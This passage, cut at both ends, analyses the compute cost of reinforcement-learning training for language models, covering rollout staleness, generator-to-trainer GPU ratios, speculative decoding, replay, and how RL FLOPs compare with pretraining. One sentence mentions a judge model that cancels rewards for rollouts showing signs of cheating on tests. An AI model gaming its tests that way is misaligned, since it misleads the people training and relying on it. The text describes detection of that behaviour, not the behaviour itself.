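1. The generator works on up to 110,000 rollouts at once. When a rollout calls a tool, the command runs in a sandbox on a third group of machines, spread over more than 20 clusters.
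2. A finished rollout receives its reward and goes into a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds enough rollouts, the trainer takes a batch and computes an update, while the generator carries on.
4. The generator fetches the new weights from the trainer's memory in about 12 seconds, as an in-flight update like Olmo 3's.

Generation and training need GPUs at the same time, so they normally run on separate pools. The training system in *Miles v0.1* (2026) does not allow fully asynchronous runs on shared GPUs.

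*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that separate pools require more GPUs overall, which is a drawback for smaller teams. It uses one shared pool instead. Once enough rollouts have finished, the system holds back new generation requests, computes an update and then resumes generation. No update has to wait for the slowest rollout, but the GPUs still alternate between generation and training.

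In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed both layouts on software-engineering tasks with a 20-billion-parameter model. A training step took 1,164 seconds when generation and updates took turns on the same GPUs, and 572 seconds with separate pools. They kept the number of simultaneous rollouts the same, so separate pools were faster but did not necessarily use fewer GPU-hours.

### How old the training data may be

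The drawback of in-flight updates is staleness, which is how many versions old a token is when the trainer uses it. Garg and Li (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a rollout begun by version *t* of the model and continued by versions *t* + 1 and *t* + 2. If the trainer uses it at version *t* + 3, its tokens are three, two and one versions old.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide it into two parts. If version *v* wrote a token, the rollout finished at version *c* and the trainer uses it at version *j*, then

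$$\text{staleness} = (c - v) + (j - c)$$

The first part builds up during generation and grows with rollout length, while the second builds up in the buffer and grows with the backlog. In the example above, if the rollout finished at version *t* + 2, its earliest tokens gained two versions of staleness during generation, and every token then gained one more in the buffer.

Stale data can slow learning. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different limits on staleness. Looser limits slowed early progress, most clearly at eight versions. But a tight limit brings back the waiting that asynchronous training is meant to remove. With a limit of two in Garg and Li's example, the trainer would have to delay an update until the rollout finished.

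Developers limit stale rollouts in very different ways. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 16 versions in their large coding runs. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule based on the fraction of a rollout's tokens that are still fresh. Reflection set no hard limit on the age of a token in Beam, but it limited how many rollouts could start and how many finished ones could wait. It also discarded rollouts that missed the deadline for their task type.

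Beam's tokens were on average five versions old when the trainer used them. Reflection measured the effect of this staleness by comparing the probabilities that the generator and the trainer gave to the same tokens. The typical divergence was 2.2 × 10^-4, where zero means identical probabilities. It was 0.87 × 10^-4 just after a restart, when the generator had the newest weights. Staleness therefore accounts for roughly 60% of a small divergence, and the rest comes from differences between the two systems' calculations.

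The largest source of staleness in Beam was uneven progress within groups. Because GRPO needs the whole group's rewards, a rollout that finishes in ten minutes may have to wait hours for the others. A bigger trainer would increase the staleness, since it would update the model more times during the wait.

Discarding old rollouts keeps the data fresh but wastes the compute that produced them. Li and colleagues reject finished rollouts when the buffer grows beyond a target size. If 1,500 rollouts are waiting and the target is 1,000, the system aims to reject a third, starting with those it scores as most stale. Their method matched synchronous training's performance with 47% less GPU time. But rejecting a third of the tokens raises the rollout share of FLOPs from 25% to 33%, by the formula used earlier.

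The choice of which rollouts to discard also affects what the model learns. Long rollouts become more stale and often come from harder problems, so a simple staleness limit favours easy problems. Li and colleagues reduce the penalty for staleness that builds up during generation when the newer model would still assign the text similar probabilities. A related bias appears at the start of an asynchronous run, when only short rollouts have finished. The system in *Solar Open 2* takes rollout length into account when selecting batches.

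### Matching the speeds of the two pools

In an asynchronous run, generation's share of GPU-hours depends on how the developer divides the GPUs between generation and training. Beam used 3.9 to 5.4 generation GPUs for every training GPU, so generation took 80% to 84% of the GPU-hours, compared with 71% for Olmo 3's larger reasoning model. At the peak GPU counts, generation alone used about 1.8 times as many GPU-days as pretraining.

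Garg and Li explain how to choose the ratio. Let *n*<sub>g</sub> and *n*<sub>t</sub> be the numbers of generating and training GPUs, *b* the number of rollouts that each generating GPU decodes together, ℓ(*b*) the time for one decoding step, and *v* the tokens per second that each training GPU processes. Each decoding step adds one token to each of the *b* rollouts, so the pools are balanced when

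$$n_g \times \frac{b}{\ell(b)} = n_t \times v$$

With too few generating GPUs, the trainer runs out of data. With too many, finished rollouts pile up and grow stale.

If Beam's pools were balanced and the trainer used every token once, each training GPU processed about four to five times as many tokens per second as each generating GPU generated. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token, so the trainer's utilisation would have been 12 to 16 times the generator's, counting only generated tokens. The actual gap was smaller because the generator also had to process a great deal of input text.

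A poor split of GPUs between generation and training leaves some of them idle. In Chen and colleagues' GLM-5 run, generation and training had 128 GPUs each. The trainer spent 74% of its time waiting, because it could use rollouts five times as fast as the generator delivered useful ones. A ratio of about five generating GPUs to each training GPU would have balanced the run, and that ratio is within Beam's range. But a developer can't always give training so few GPUs, because the model and its training data must still fit in their memory.

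Before the main run, Reflection found that adding rollouts beyond the generator's capacity slowed each one without increasing total output. During the run, it started more rollouts when the trainer was waiting and fewer when tokens were getting too old.

The right ratio changes as the model learns. In Luo and colleagues' software-engineering run, average responses grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens over 60 steps, and in their web-research run they grew from under 3,000 to about 40,000. Longer rollouts mean smaller batches, so the generator's output falls. Beam's typical response length was fairly stable while the task mix stayed the same. Reflection changed the mix five times, and the larger shifts in length came when it moved toward longer agentic tasks.

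### What agentic work adds to the cost

Agentic rollouts use GPU time beyond ordinary decoding because the model waits for tools, reprocesses a growing conversation, and may need other models to score its output.

A rollout generates no tokens while it waits for a tool, but the generator can work on other rollouts in the meantime if enough are ready. Luo and colleagues tested this with a fixed number of sandboxes. When the system used the same limit for preparing sandboxes and for running rollouts, it generated 147 tokens per second. Allowing more rollouts to run raised this to 410. However, a paused rollout may still keep its attention cache in memory. Beam's generator kept space reserved for rollouts during tool calls, which limited how many others it could accept.

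Tool calls also make the slowest rollouts slower. *HEDDLE* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides a rollout's duration into queueing, generation and tool time. Many systems treat every turn as a new request, so a rollout with 50 tool calls may queue 50 times. They can also send the next turn to a less busy GPU, but that GPU lacks the rollout's cache and must process the conversation again. Beam's generator avoided this reprocessing by keeping each rollout on the same GPU across turns. *HEDDLE* instead moves the cache to another GPU while the tool is running.

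Rereading can add a lot of processing even when the cache works well. Suppose a rollout has 50 turns, and in each the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 500. Each turn submits the whole conversation so far, which adds up to about 1.2 million input tokens, while the model writes only 25,000. If the cache supplies 94% of the input, the generator still processes about 74,000 input tokens, three times as many as it writes. About a third of these are new tool output, and the rest is text it has processed before.

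Beam's cache supplied more than 94% of input tokens, but uncached input tokens still outnumbered generated tokens for much of the run. This was partly because of weight updates. When new weights arrived in the middle of a turn, the generator finished the turn with the old cache, then reprocessed the whole conversation with the new weights at the next turn. Olmo 3's generator avoided this work by keeping the old cache. Prefill is much faster per token than decoding, so these token counts do not measure how much GPU time the reprocessing took.

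New tool output leaves the rollout share of FLOPs at 25%, while repeated text raises it. The generator uses 2*N* FLOPs on each token of tool output, and the trainer must also process that token, at 6*N*, because the model's later tokens depend on it. Repeated text adds work only for the generator, at 2*N* per token. If the generator rereads one token for every token it writes, the rollout share rises to 40%.

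Judging rollouts takes additional compute that is part of neither generation nor updates. In software and terminal tasks, a judge model looked for signs of cheating in rollouts that had passed the automated tests, and could cancel their reward. It read only the final code changes, so it probably needed far less compute than the rollout. For office tasks such as reports and spreadsheets, a judge with its own tools inspected the files and checked the calculations, which could take much more compute. Reflection doesn't give the size of these judges or the number of GPUs they used.

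### The rollout length at which FLOPs would be equal

Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs (6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion). Without an average rollout length, the equivalent figure for reinforcement learning is unknown, but it is possible to work out how long the rollouts would have to be for the totals to match. If *D* is the number of pretraining tokens, *R* the number of rollouts and *L* their average length, the totals are equal when

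$$8N \times R \times L = 6N \times D, \quad \text{so} \quad L = \frac{0.75\,D}{R}$$

Model size cancels out. With 100 million rollouts, each would need about 180,000 generated tokens to reach the threshold. Tool output and rereading lower that threshold, as the table shows, while having fewer rollouts raises it.

| Work for each generated token | FLOPs per active parameter | Rollout share of FLOPs | Break-even length (100 million rollouts) | Break-even length (80 million rollouts) |
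|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation and one update | 8 | 25% | 179,000 | 223,000 |
| Plus one reread token | 10 | 40% | 143,000 | 179,000 |
| Plus one token of tool output | 16 | 25% | 89,000 | 112,000 |

These counts leave out attention, judges and the forward passes that Beam's trainer repeated to save memory. The usual definition of utilisation also excludes these repeated passes.

Beam's rollouts were probably shorter than 180,000 tokens. To reach that length in the median duration of 12 minutes, a rollout would have had to produce 250 tokens per second without stopping for tools. The highest speed for a single user in Reflection's serving tests was 199 tokens per second, with weights compressed to four bits. This evidence is only suggestive, because the slowest rollouts could raise the average well above the median.

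The trainer's capacity is stronger evidence. Its 1,920 GPUs would have needed an average utilisation of 24% to train on 180,000 tokens from each of 100 million rollouts in 28 days. Pretraining reached only 21% when running steadily, and midtraining reached 13.7% with contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. At midtraining's utilisation, the trainer could have processed 57,000 to 102,000 tokens per rollout, including tool output. Reinforcement learning would then have taken 32% to 57% as many FLOPs as pretraining. Any time the trainer spent waiting would lower those figures.

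The generator's speed suggests a lower total. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test that replayed recorded coding sessions. With 16-bit weights and 50 tokens per second for each session, each GPU generated about 120 tokens per second. At that rate, 8,576 GPUs would produce 2.5 trillion tokens in four weeks, or 25,000 per rollout. The run would have taken 14% as many FLOPs as pretraining, or 28% if the rollouts contained as much tool output as generated text. These figures are not an upper limit, because larger batches could have raised the generator's total output, though each rollout would have been slower.

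Discarded rollouts and rereading could narrow the gap, since they add arithmetic to generation but not to training. But even if the trainer ran at 13.7% utilisation for the whole four weeks, the run would match pretraining's arithmetic only if the generator read and wrote four times as many tokens as the trainer used.

If reinforcement learning used between 14% and 57% of pretraining's FLOPs, its GPU utilisation averaged about 0.8% to 3.3%. Pretraining utilisation averaged about 13% over 21.9 days, including interruptions.

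## Runs where updates cost more, and methods that cut rollout cost

Updates can take more time than rollouts when answers are short or the trainer is inefficient. CantoneseLLM v2 is a pair of open models that reason in Cantonese. In the first reinforcement-learning stage for one of them, updates took 41% of the time and generation took 23%, but in the second stage generation took 87%.

### One model with short and long answers

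In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO: a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The first stage used school arithmetic to teach both models to follow an output format and reason in Cantonese. The second covered six kinds of task, including mathematics and programming, and raised the length limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Generation and updates alternated on the same H100s, so each one's share of time is also its share of GPU-hours.

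| Part of the first stage | 8-billion model | 30-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 37% | 23% |
| Update | 22% | 41% |
| Computing token probabilities | 16% | 28% |
| Waking the generator and sending it new weights | 15% | 5% |
| Other | 10% | 3% |

The larger model's average step in the first stage took 96 seconds, 23 of them for generation. In the second stage, the median step took 889 seconds, 770 of them for generation. Generation time rose 34-fold, while the rest of the step rose from 74 to 119 seconds. Steps in the second stage had 192 rollouts instead of 128 and ran on 16 GPUs instead of 8.

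Longer answers explain most of the change. Rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens in the second stage, and some reached the length limit. The first-stage average is less certain. It would be about 240 tokens if the reported speed of 1,373 tokens per second covers generation alone, or about 1,040 if it covers the whole step.

Generation time depends more on the longest answers than on the average length. If one rollout reached the limit in every second-stage step and all decoding steps took equally long, stopping every rollout at 3,700 tokens would have cut generation to 174 seconds, or 59% of the step. The batches were also small. With four GPUs per copy of the model, as in the first stage, each copy had 48 rollouts, while a model with ten times as many total parameters as active ones needs about 3,000 to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy.

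The first-stage split also reflects slow updates. Cheng and colleagues trained the larger model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The backward pass needs no gradients for the frozen weights, so it takes about 2*N* FLOPs per token instead of 4*N*. The trainer also repeated the forward pass to save memory, which brings the update back to about 6*N*. Computing token probabilities with both the current model and the reference model adds 4*N*. Generation therefore took about 17% of the FLOPs and 23% of the time, and the other passes ran at only 1.7 times its utilisation. For the smaller model, which had all its weights trained, the same calculation gives a utilisation ratio of 5.7.

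The larger model uses fewer than half as many parameters per token as the smaller one, but its updates and probability passes took 22 GPU-hours, compared with 4 for the smaller model. If the two models trained on similar numbers of tokens, the larger one's GPUs did less than a tenth as much arithmetic per hour. Short rollouts probably gave each of its 128 experts too little work at a time, while the GPUs still had to exchange data at every layer. The trainer also did not pack short rollouts into longer sequences.

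Longer rollouts use the trainer's hardware more fully, and the second stage dropped the reference model. By a similar count, utilisation in the second stage was at least 26 times as high outside generation as during it. Fixed overheads also took up a smaller share of each step. For the smaller model, reactivating the generator and sending it weights took about 10 seconds per step in the first stage. The same 10 seconds would be 2% of its median second-stage step, in which generation took 81% of the time.

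Before the second stage, Cheng and colleagues used about 97,000 rollouts to test 13,225 questions, then removed the 46% that the larger model always or never solved. The larger model's training run used 57,600 rollouts. Without the filter, it would have needed about 50,000 more to get the same number from useful questions, so the test used about twice as many rollouts as it saved in this run. Filtering also avoided useless updates, and the smaller model's run reused some of the test results. If all rollouts were equally long, including the test raises generation's share of the larger model's second-stage FLOPs from 20% to 40%.

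### Thomson's larger training pool

Thomson is a family of models that Thomson Reuters built from open Qwen models for legal, tax and journalism work. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) list more GPUs for updates than for rollouts, whereas Olmo 3 and Beam used more for rollouts.

For the smaller, 35-billion-parameter model, the paper's table lists 64 GPUs on eight servers for policy training and 16 GPUs on four servers for rollouts. The figure of 16 conflicts with another entry in the table, which lists four copies of the model for generation, each spread over eight GPUs, for a total of 32. Four rollout servers would also have 32 GPUs if they had eight each, like the training servers. Generation therefore had either 20% or 33% of the GPUs, depending on which count is correct. The larger, 397-billion-parameter model had 128 GPUs for training and 80 for rollouts, so generation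 had 38%.

The workload could explain such a split. In the first of two reinforcement-learning stages, the model continues from a point in a recorded research task rather than carrying out a whole one. For example, it might choose the next search or condense documents that an earlier model retrieved. It may therefore read a lot and write little.

Suppose eight attempts start from the same 20,000 tokens of recorded text and each adds 1,000. The generator can read the shared text once and then write 8,000 tokens. A simple trainer processes the shared text again with every attempt, so it handles 168,000 tokens in all. Generation accounts for 5% of the FLOPs. Even if decoding runs at a tenth of the trainer's utilisation, generation takes 17% of GPU time. These lengths are illustrative, but Thomson's preceding training stage used similar recorded material with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens.

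This explanation fits the second stage less well, because in that stage the model works through complete tasks over many turns. The training pool may also have needed a minimum number of GPUs to have enough memory, since the trainer updates all the weights. The split gives only the number of GPUs in each pool, and some of the training GPUs may have been idle much of the time.

### How far faster rollouts can shorten a run

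When generation and updates alternate, speeding up rollouts leaves the rest of the step unchanged. Let *s* be the rollout share of step time and *k* the factor by which rollouts become faster. The whole step becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If rollouts take a share *s* of training time, speeding them up can make training at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, by Amdahl's law. For the larger CantoneseLLM model, doubling the speed of generation would have made the first stage only 1.13 times as fast and the second 1.76 times as fast. The upper limits for the two stages are 1.3 and 7.5.

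The fraction of step time saved is *s* multiplied by the fraction of rollout time saved. Each cut in rollout time also lowers *s*, so the next cut of the same proportion saves a smaller fraction of step time.

Asynchronous training needs a different calculation because the generation and training GPUs work at the same time. Faster rollouts speed up the run only until the trainer no longer has to wait for them. After that, the developer has to move GPUs from generation to training to speed it up further.

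### Speculative decoding: more arithmetic in less time

Speculative decoding makes use of the arithmetic units that ordinary decoding leaves idle. It works in blocks:

1. A cheap method, called the drafter, proposes the next few tokens one after another.
2. The main model processes all the proposed tokens together, as it would in prefill.
3. It keeps them up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself.
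4. The drafter continues from there.

With a suitable acceptance rule, the finished text follows the same probabilities as if the main model had written it alone, so the method need not change what the model learns from. If the main model accepts each drafted token with probability α and the drafter proposes *m* at a time, a block produces on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{m+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. Reinforcement learning complicates the choice of drafter because the main model keeps changing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientRollout*, make a new drafter at every training step by compressing the current model's main weights to four bits, which takes one to three seconds. The compressed copy reads much less from memory per token. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the main model accepted 98% of its proposals, and blocks averaging 8.3 proposals produced 8.6 tokens.

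When batches are large, checking extra tokens slows the GPU down because its arithmetic units are already busy. Kim and colleagues therefore leave speculation off until enough rollouts have finished for a calibrated model of the hardware to predict a gain. Their tests used 1,024 rollouts per step on eight A100s, so each GPU started with 128. Speculation stayed off for only the first 6% to 11% of decoding steps. With a 14-billion-parameter model, speculating from the start made rollouts 4% slower, while the full method, which also adjusts the number of proposals, cut rollout time by 17%.

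Before the change, rollouts took 57% to 68% of step time in these tests. The change helped the 7-billion-parameter model most, cutting rollout time by 24% and step time by 16%. In a further test with a limit of 16,000 tokens and less random sampling, it cut rollout time by 40% and step time by 34%, which implies that rollouts had taken about 85% of the step.

The same GPUs did the work in less time, so GPU-hours fell, but FLOPs rose. Compressing the weights makes them faster to read but does not reduce the number of operations. A block of 8.3 proposed tokens requires 8.3 drafter passes and 9.3 token checks, each using about 2*N* FLOPs, to produce 8.6 tokens. Generation therefore takes about twice as many FLOPs as ordinary decoding while speculation is on. If speculation were on throughout, the rollout share of FLOPs would rise from 25% to about 41%, while the rollout share of GPU time fell.

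A much smaller drafter adds little arithmetic of its own, but the main model still uses compute to check proposals it rejects. Kim and colleagues also tested a small trained drafter with the 7-billion-parameter model. The drafter proposed three tokens at a time, and the main model checked four tokens for every 2.1 it kept, on average. Rollout time fell by less than 1%.

*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecActor, a system that accepts more wasted drafting in exchange for speed. It runs the drafter on separate GPUs and lets it continue before the main model has checked its earlier proposals, so one rejection can discard several drafted blocks. When only a few long rollouts remain, SpecActor uses idle GPUs to try several drafters on the same rollout and keeps the result of whichever finishes first.

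SpecActor made rollouts 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast on average and whole training runs 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast. The 2.3 is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure of 70% to 80% for the share of time spent on rollouts. At 80%, even the best reported rollout speed-up of 2.7 would make a step only twice as fast. Even then, an overall speed-up of 2.3 would require a rollout share of about 90%, so it probably comes from a run with a higher share or from a comparison with a slower baseline.

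### Scheduling around the longest rollouts

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found in *TAILROLL* that spreading the work more evenly often does not shorten the step, even though GPUs spend time waiting for a few long rollouts. The rollout phase takes at least as long as the longest rollout or the average work per copy of the model, whichever is greater. In all their workloads, the longest rollout set the limit, and the phase usually ended within 1% of it.

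On a test workload with mostly short answers and a few very long ones, a scheduler given the length of every answer in advance reduced rollout time only from 90.0 to 89.8 seconds.

TAILROLL instead acts while the rollouts are running. It can move a rollout to a less busy copy of the model, which processes the text so far in one prefill and continues generating. It can also stop a long rollout once enough others in its GRPO group have finished (three in the full system). The trainer then excludes the unfinished answer from the loss.

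On the workload with mostly short answers, moving rollouts between GPUs cut idle time from 17% to 9% of the rollout phase but barely shortened the phase. It saved almost no GPU-hours because the GPUs stayed reserved until the longest rollout finished. The extra prefill slightly increased FLOPs. Moving rollouts helps more when many long ones are still running, because each one decodes faster once others leave its GPU. On competition mathematics with a limit of 8,000 tokens, it cut rollout time by 12%.

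Stopping rollouts early cut it by 25% on the same task. This saves arithmetic as well as GPU-hours and elapsed time, since the model never generates the remaining tokens. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the two methods together cut rollout time by 34%, from 1,946 to 1,287 seconds, and step time by 22%, from 3,135 to 2,447 seconds. Multiplying the reported speeds by these rollout times suggests that the model generated about 12% fewer tokens per step.

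Early stopping changes the training data, because the model learns less from its longest answers. Rewards were no lower than in the unmodified runs, but these were single comparisons on one set of problems.

The results from EfficientRollout and TAILROLL can test the step-time formula. The predictions below assume that the time spent outside the rollout phase did not change.

| Run | Rollout share before | Cut in rollout time | Predicted cut in step time | Measured cut |
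|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientRollout, Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 24% | 15% | 16% |
| EfficientRollout, Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 17% | 10% | 11% |
| EfficientRollout, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 11% | 8% | 7% |
| TAILROLL, 8,000 tokens | 66% | 24% | 16% | 21% |
| TAILROLL, 16,000 tokens | 62% | 34% | 21% | 22% |

The only large difference is in TAILROLL's 8,000-token run, where the rest of the step also became 16% shorter, probably because stopping answers early left the trainer with fewer tokens to process.

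### Training on a rollout more than once

Replay reuses recent rollouts in later updates, so each update needs fewer new ones. Unlike the other methods, it can reduce the number of rollouts a run needs. But reused rollouts are staler, which can slow learning.

Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *ReFlow* that reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's rollouts slowed learning and lowered the final reward. They also cite an earlier method, RePO, whose extra updates on old rollouts added about 15% to training time. Their system fills up to half of a batch with old rollouts when new ones are late, gives the old ones half the weight in the loss, and discards any that are more than one model version old.

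In an asynchronous run with an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, the trainer was idle 56% of the time with a conventional system and 16% with ReFlow. ReFlow also moves GPUs between the two pools during the run, so replay does not account for the whole improvement.

Tian and colleagues report up to 2.06 times the throughput of other systems, but they count every token the trainer processes, including reused ones. If half the tokens in the best case were reused, the trainer received new tokens only 1.03 times as fast as in the slowest comparison system. Their training curves for two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, are more useful because they show reward reaching a similar level in less elapsed time.

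Replay can cut GPU-hours per step much more than FLOPs. Suppose generation takes 80% of a synchronous step, and replay halves both the number of new rollouts and the time spent generating them. Each step then takes 60% as long, so the run uses fewer GPU-hours if it needs less than 1.67 times as many updates. FLOPs per trained token fall only from 8*N* to 7*N*, so total FLOPs fall only if the run needs less than 1.14 times as many updates. If it needs between 1.14 and 1.67 times as many, replay reduces GPU-hours but increases total FLOPs. The time saving would be smaller if one long rollout still delayed each step.

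## Comparing reinforcement-learning FLOPs with pretraining FLOPs

AI companies rarely give a unit when they compare reinforcement-learning compute with pretraining compute. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it announced that it had used Colossus, its 200,000-GPU cluster, for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". The announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), doesn't specify whether this means FLOPs, GPU-hours or money. The unit matters because the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining was about 4 to 20 times as high in GPU-hours as in FLOPs for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Olmo 3's larger reasoning model and Beam.

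### What xAI disclosed about Grok 4

The unit is also missing from other statements from the launch, which use different baselines. The announcement mentions "over an order of magnitude more compute" than before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports this as ten times the computing power xAI had used for reinforcement learning on Grok 3. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as any rival model. Elon Musk said that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", with one tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

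Musk's second tenfold increase can't refer to total training compute if the other claims are right. A chart in the launch video showed the same amount of pretraining compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and about as much reinforcement-learning compute as pretraining compute for Grok 4. If pretraining counts as 1 and Grok 3's reinforcement learning used a tenth as much compute as Grok 4's, the totals are 1.1 for Grok 3 and 2 for Grok 4, which is only a 1.8-fold increase.

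xAI also reports that new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as compute-efficient. If all of that gain came from higher utilisation, ten times the FLOPs would take only 1.7 times the GPU-hours. If it came from learning more from each rollout, utilisation would be unchanged and ten times the FLOPs would take ten times the GPU-hours. Outsiders can't check either reading by counting rollouts and parameters, as they can for R1-Zero. At the time of the launch, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI had published neither a model card nor a description of how it built the model.

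### Nesov's inference from prices

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, took the parity to be in GPU time and used the prices that customers pay to estimate what it would mean in FLOPs. His argument runs as follows:

1. Reading a customer's input is prefill, which uses the hardware in much the same way as pretraining. Writing the output is decoding, which is also how a model generates rollouts.
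2. Both take about 2*N* FLOPs per token, but the provider pays for GPU time, not for arithmetic, so prices may reflect the GPU time that each kind of token needs.
3. Grok 3 and Grok 4 both cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a ratio of one to five.
4. Decoding may therefore get about a fifth as much arithmetic out of each GPU-hour. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning took as much GPU time as its pretraining, it might have used about five times fewer FLOPs.

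His example pretraining run uses 100,000 H100s for three months, or about 216 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is 3.1 × 10^26 FLOPs. By his argument, the same GPU time in reinforcement learning would produce about 6 × 10^25 FLOPs.

Nesov expects the gap to be widest when a model doesn't fit in one server's memory. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives Grok 4's size as 1.7 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1.7 terabytes, more than the 1.1 terabytes in a server with eight H200s. NVIDIA's newer GB200 NVL72 system has about 13 terabytes across 72 linked GPUs, so it should narrow the gap for such models.

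### Testing the factor of five

Even if prices followed GPU time exactly, the last step would not hold, because a reinforcement-learning run also includes updates, which can run at close to the speed of pretraining. Suppose they match that speed, decoding has 1/*u* of their utilisation, and the trainer uses each token once. Compared with pretraining, the run then needs more GPU time per FLOP by a factor of

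$$\frac{2u + 6}{8} = \frac{u + 3}{4}$$

If *u* is 5, the factor is 2, so with equal GPU time reinforcement learning would use half as many FLOPs as pretraining. For it to use a fifth as many, a factor of 5, *u* would have to be 17.

Prices are also a poor guide to *u*. Cursor, which makes a code editor, sells its Composer 2.5 model at two speeds. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives the standard price as $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and the fast price as $3 and $15. The fast version costs six times as much, but output is five times the price of input at both speeds. Running fewer sequences together can speed up decoding, but it raises the GPU time per output token and has much less effect on prefill. If prices followed costs, the ratio would probably change with the speed. Two companies with different models both charge exactly five times as much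 for output as for input, which suggests that the ratio is partly a pricing convention.

The ratio of output cost to input cost could be very different from the ratio of their prices, because profit margins on the two may differ. If a provider makes a gross margin of 50% on input priced at $3 and 80% on output priced at $15, its costs are $1.50 and $3, a ratio of two. If the margins are reversed, the costs are $0.60 and $7.50, a ratio of 12.5. Providers can set these margins according to demand, and customers see only the prices.

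Prices would understate the gap in training even if they matched the cost of serving customers, because a commercial service keeps its batches fuller than a training run does. For R1-Zero, generation speed differed by a factor of about eight or more.

The runs with published figures are better evidence than prices. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as many GPU-hours as its pretraining, but at 4 to 20 times lower utilisation, as in those runs, then it used 5% to 25% as many FLOPs as pretraining. Nesov's estimate of 20% is near the top of this range.

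### How Epoch AI converts tokens, hours and dollars

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of AI models, has estimated reinforcement-learning FLOPs in several ways. In a 2025 analysis of reasoning models, it based its estimate for one model on the number of tokens and for another on GPU-hours.

The token-based estimate was for Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Its reinforcement learning had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight rollouts per problem. Epoch AI took an average length of 10,000 tokens per rollout from the middle of a graph, which gives 460 million tokens in total. It then applied the usual rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter and token to get about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs. That rule covers the update but not generation. Adding 2 FLOPs per parameter and token for generation raises the total to about 5 × 10^19. An error in the average length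 could change the total by more than that.

Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 1.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, based on a reported 140,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 30%, which is typical for large training runs. This is about 0.4% of the 4 × 10^25 FLOPs used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, the model Ultra is based on. Epoch AI cautioned that utilisation could be different in reinforcement learning. At 3%, the total would be 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs.

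The assumed utilisation also affected a forecast by Epoch AI. It cited Llama-Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1 as models with more than 10^23 FLOPs of reasoning training, and concluded that the reasoning compute of leading models was probably not many orders of magnitude below that of the largest training runs, which used over 10^26 FLOPs. If reasoning compute started near R1's level and grew tenfold every three to five months, it would probably match the largest runs by 2026. But the figure for R1 was Erdil's, which was at least 30 times too high for R1-Zero. Starting 30 times lower would delay the match by four to seven months at the assumed growth rate.

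Epoch AI also assumed that a dollar buys as many FLOPs in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies were working to raise spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Epoch AI equated hundreds of millions with about 10^26 FLOPs, because DeepSeek's pretraining used 3 × 10^24 FLOPs and cost about $6 million. But R1-Zero's reinforcement learning got 5 to 11 times fewer FLOPs per dollar. At that rate, $200 million would pay for only 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOPs.

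By March 2026, Epoch AI was using a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, converted FLOPs into dollars with the formula

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{peak FLOPs per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

The article's assumed utilisation for pretraining is 15% to 35%. For reinforcement learning, it is 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The appendix treats the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a log-normal distribution, so the median is their geometric mean. This gives medians of 23% for pretraining and 3.2% for reinforcement learning. Treated the same way, the main text's range for reinforcement learning has a median of 10%. A reinforcement-learning FLOP therefore takes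 about 7 times as much chip time as a pretraining FLOP under the appendix's assumptions, but only 2.3 times as much under the main text's.

### One invented run under each rule

A hypothetical run where the right answer is known shows the effect of these choices. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 1.7 million H100-hours at about 30% utilisation. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 10 million rollouts averaging 10,000 tokens, and the trainer uses each one once. This stage takes 200,000 H100-hours. At 8*N* FLOPs per token, it uses 2.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, with an average utilisation of 3.4%.

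| Rule | Starting point | Reinforcement-learning FLOPs | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count, 8 FLOPs per parameter and token | Tokens | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.3% |
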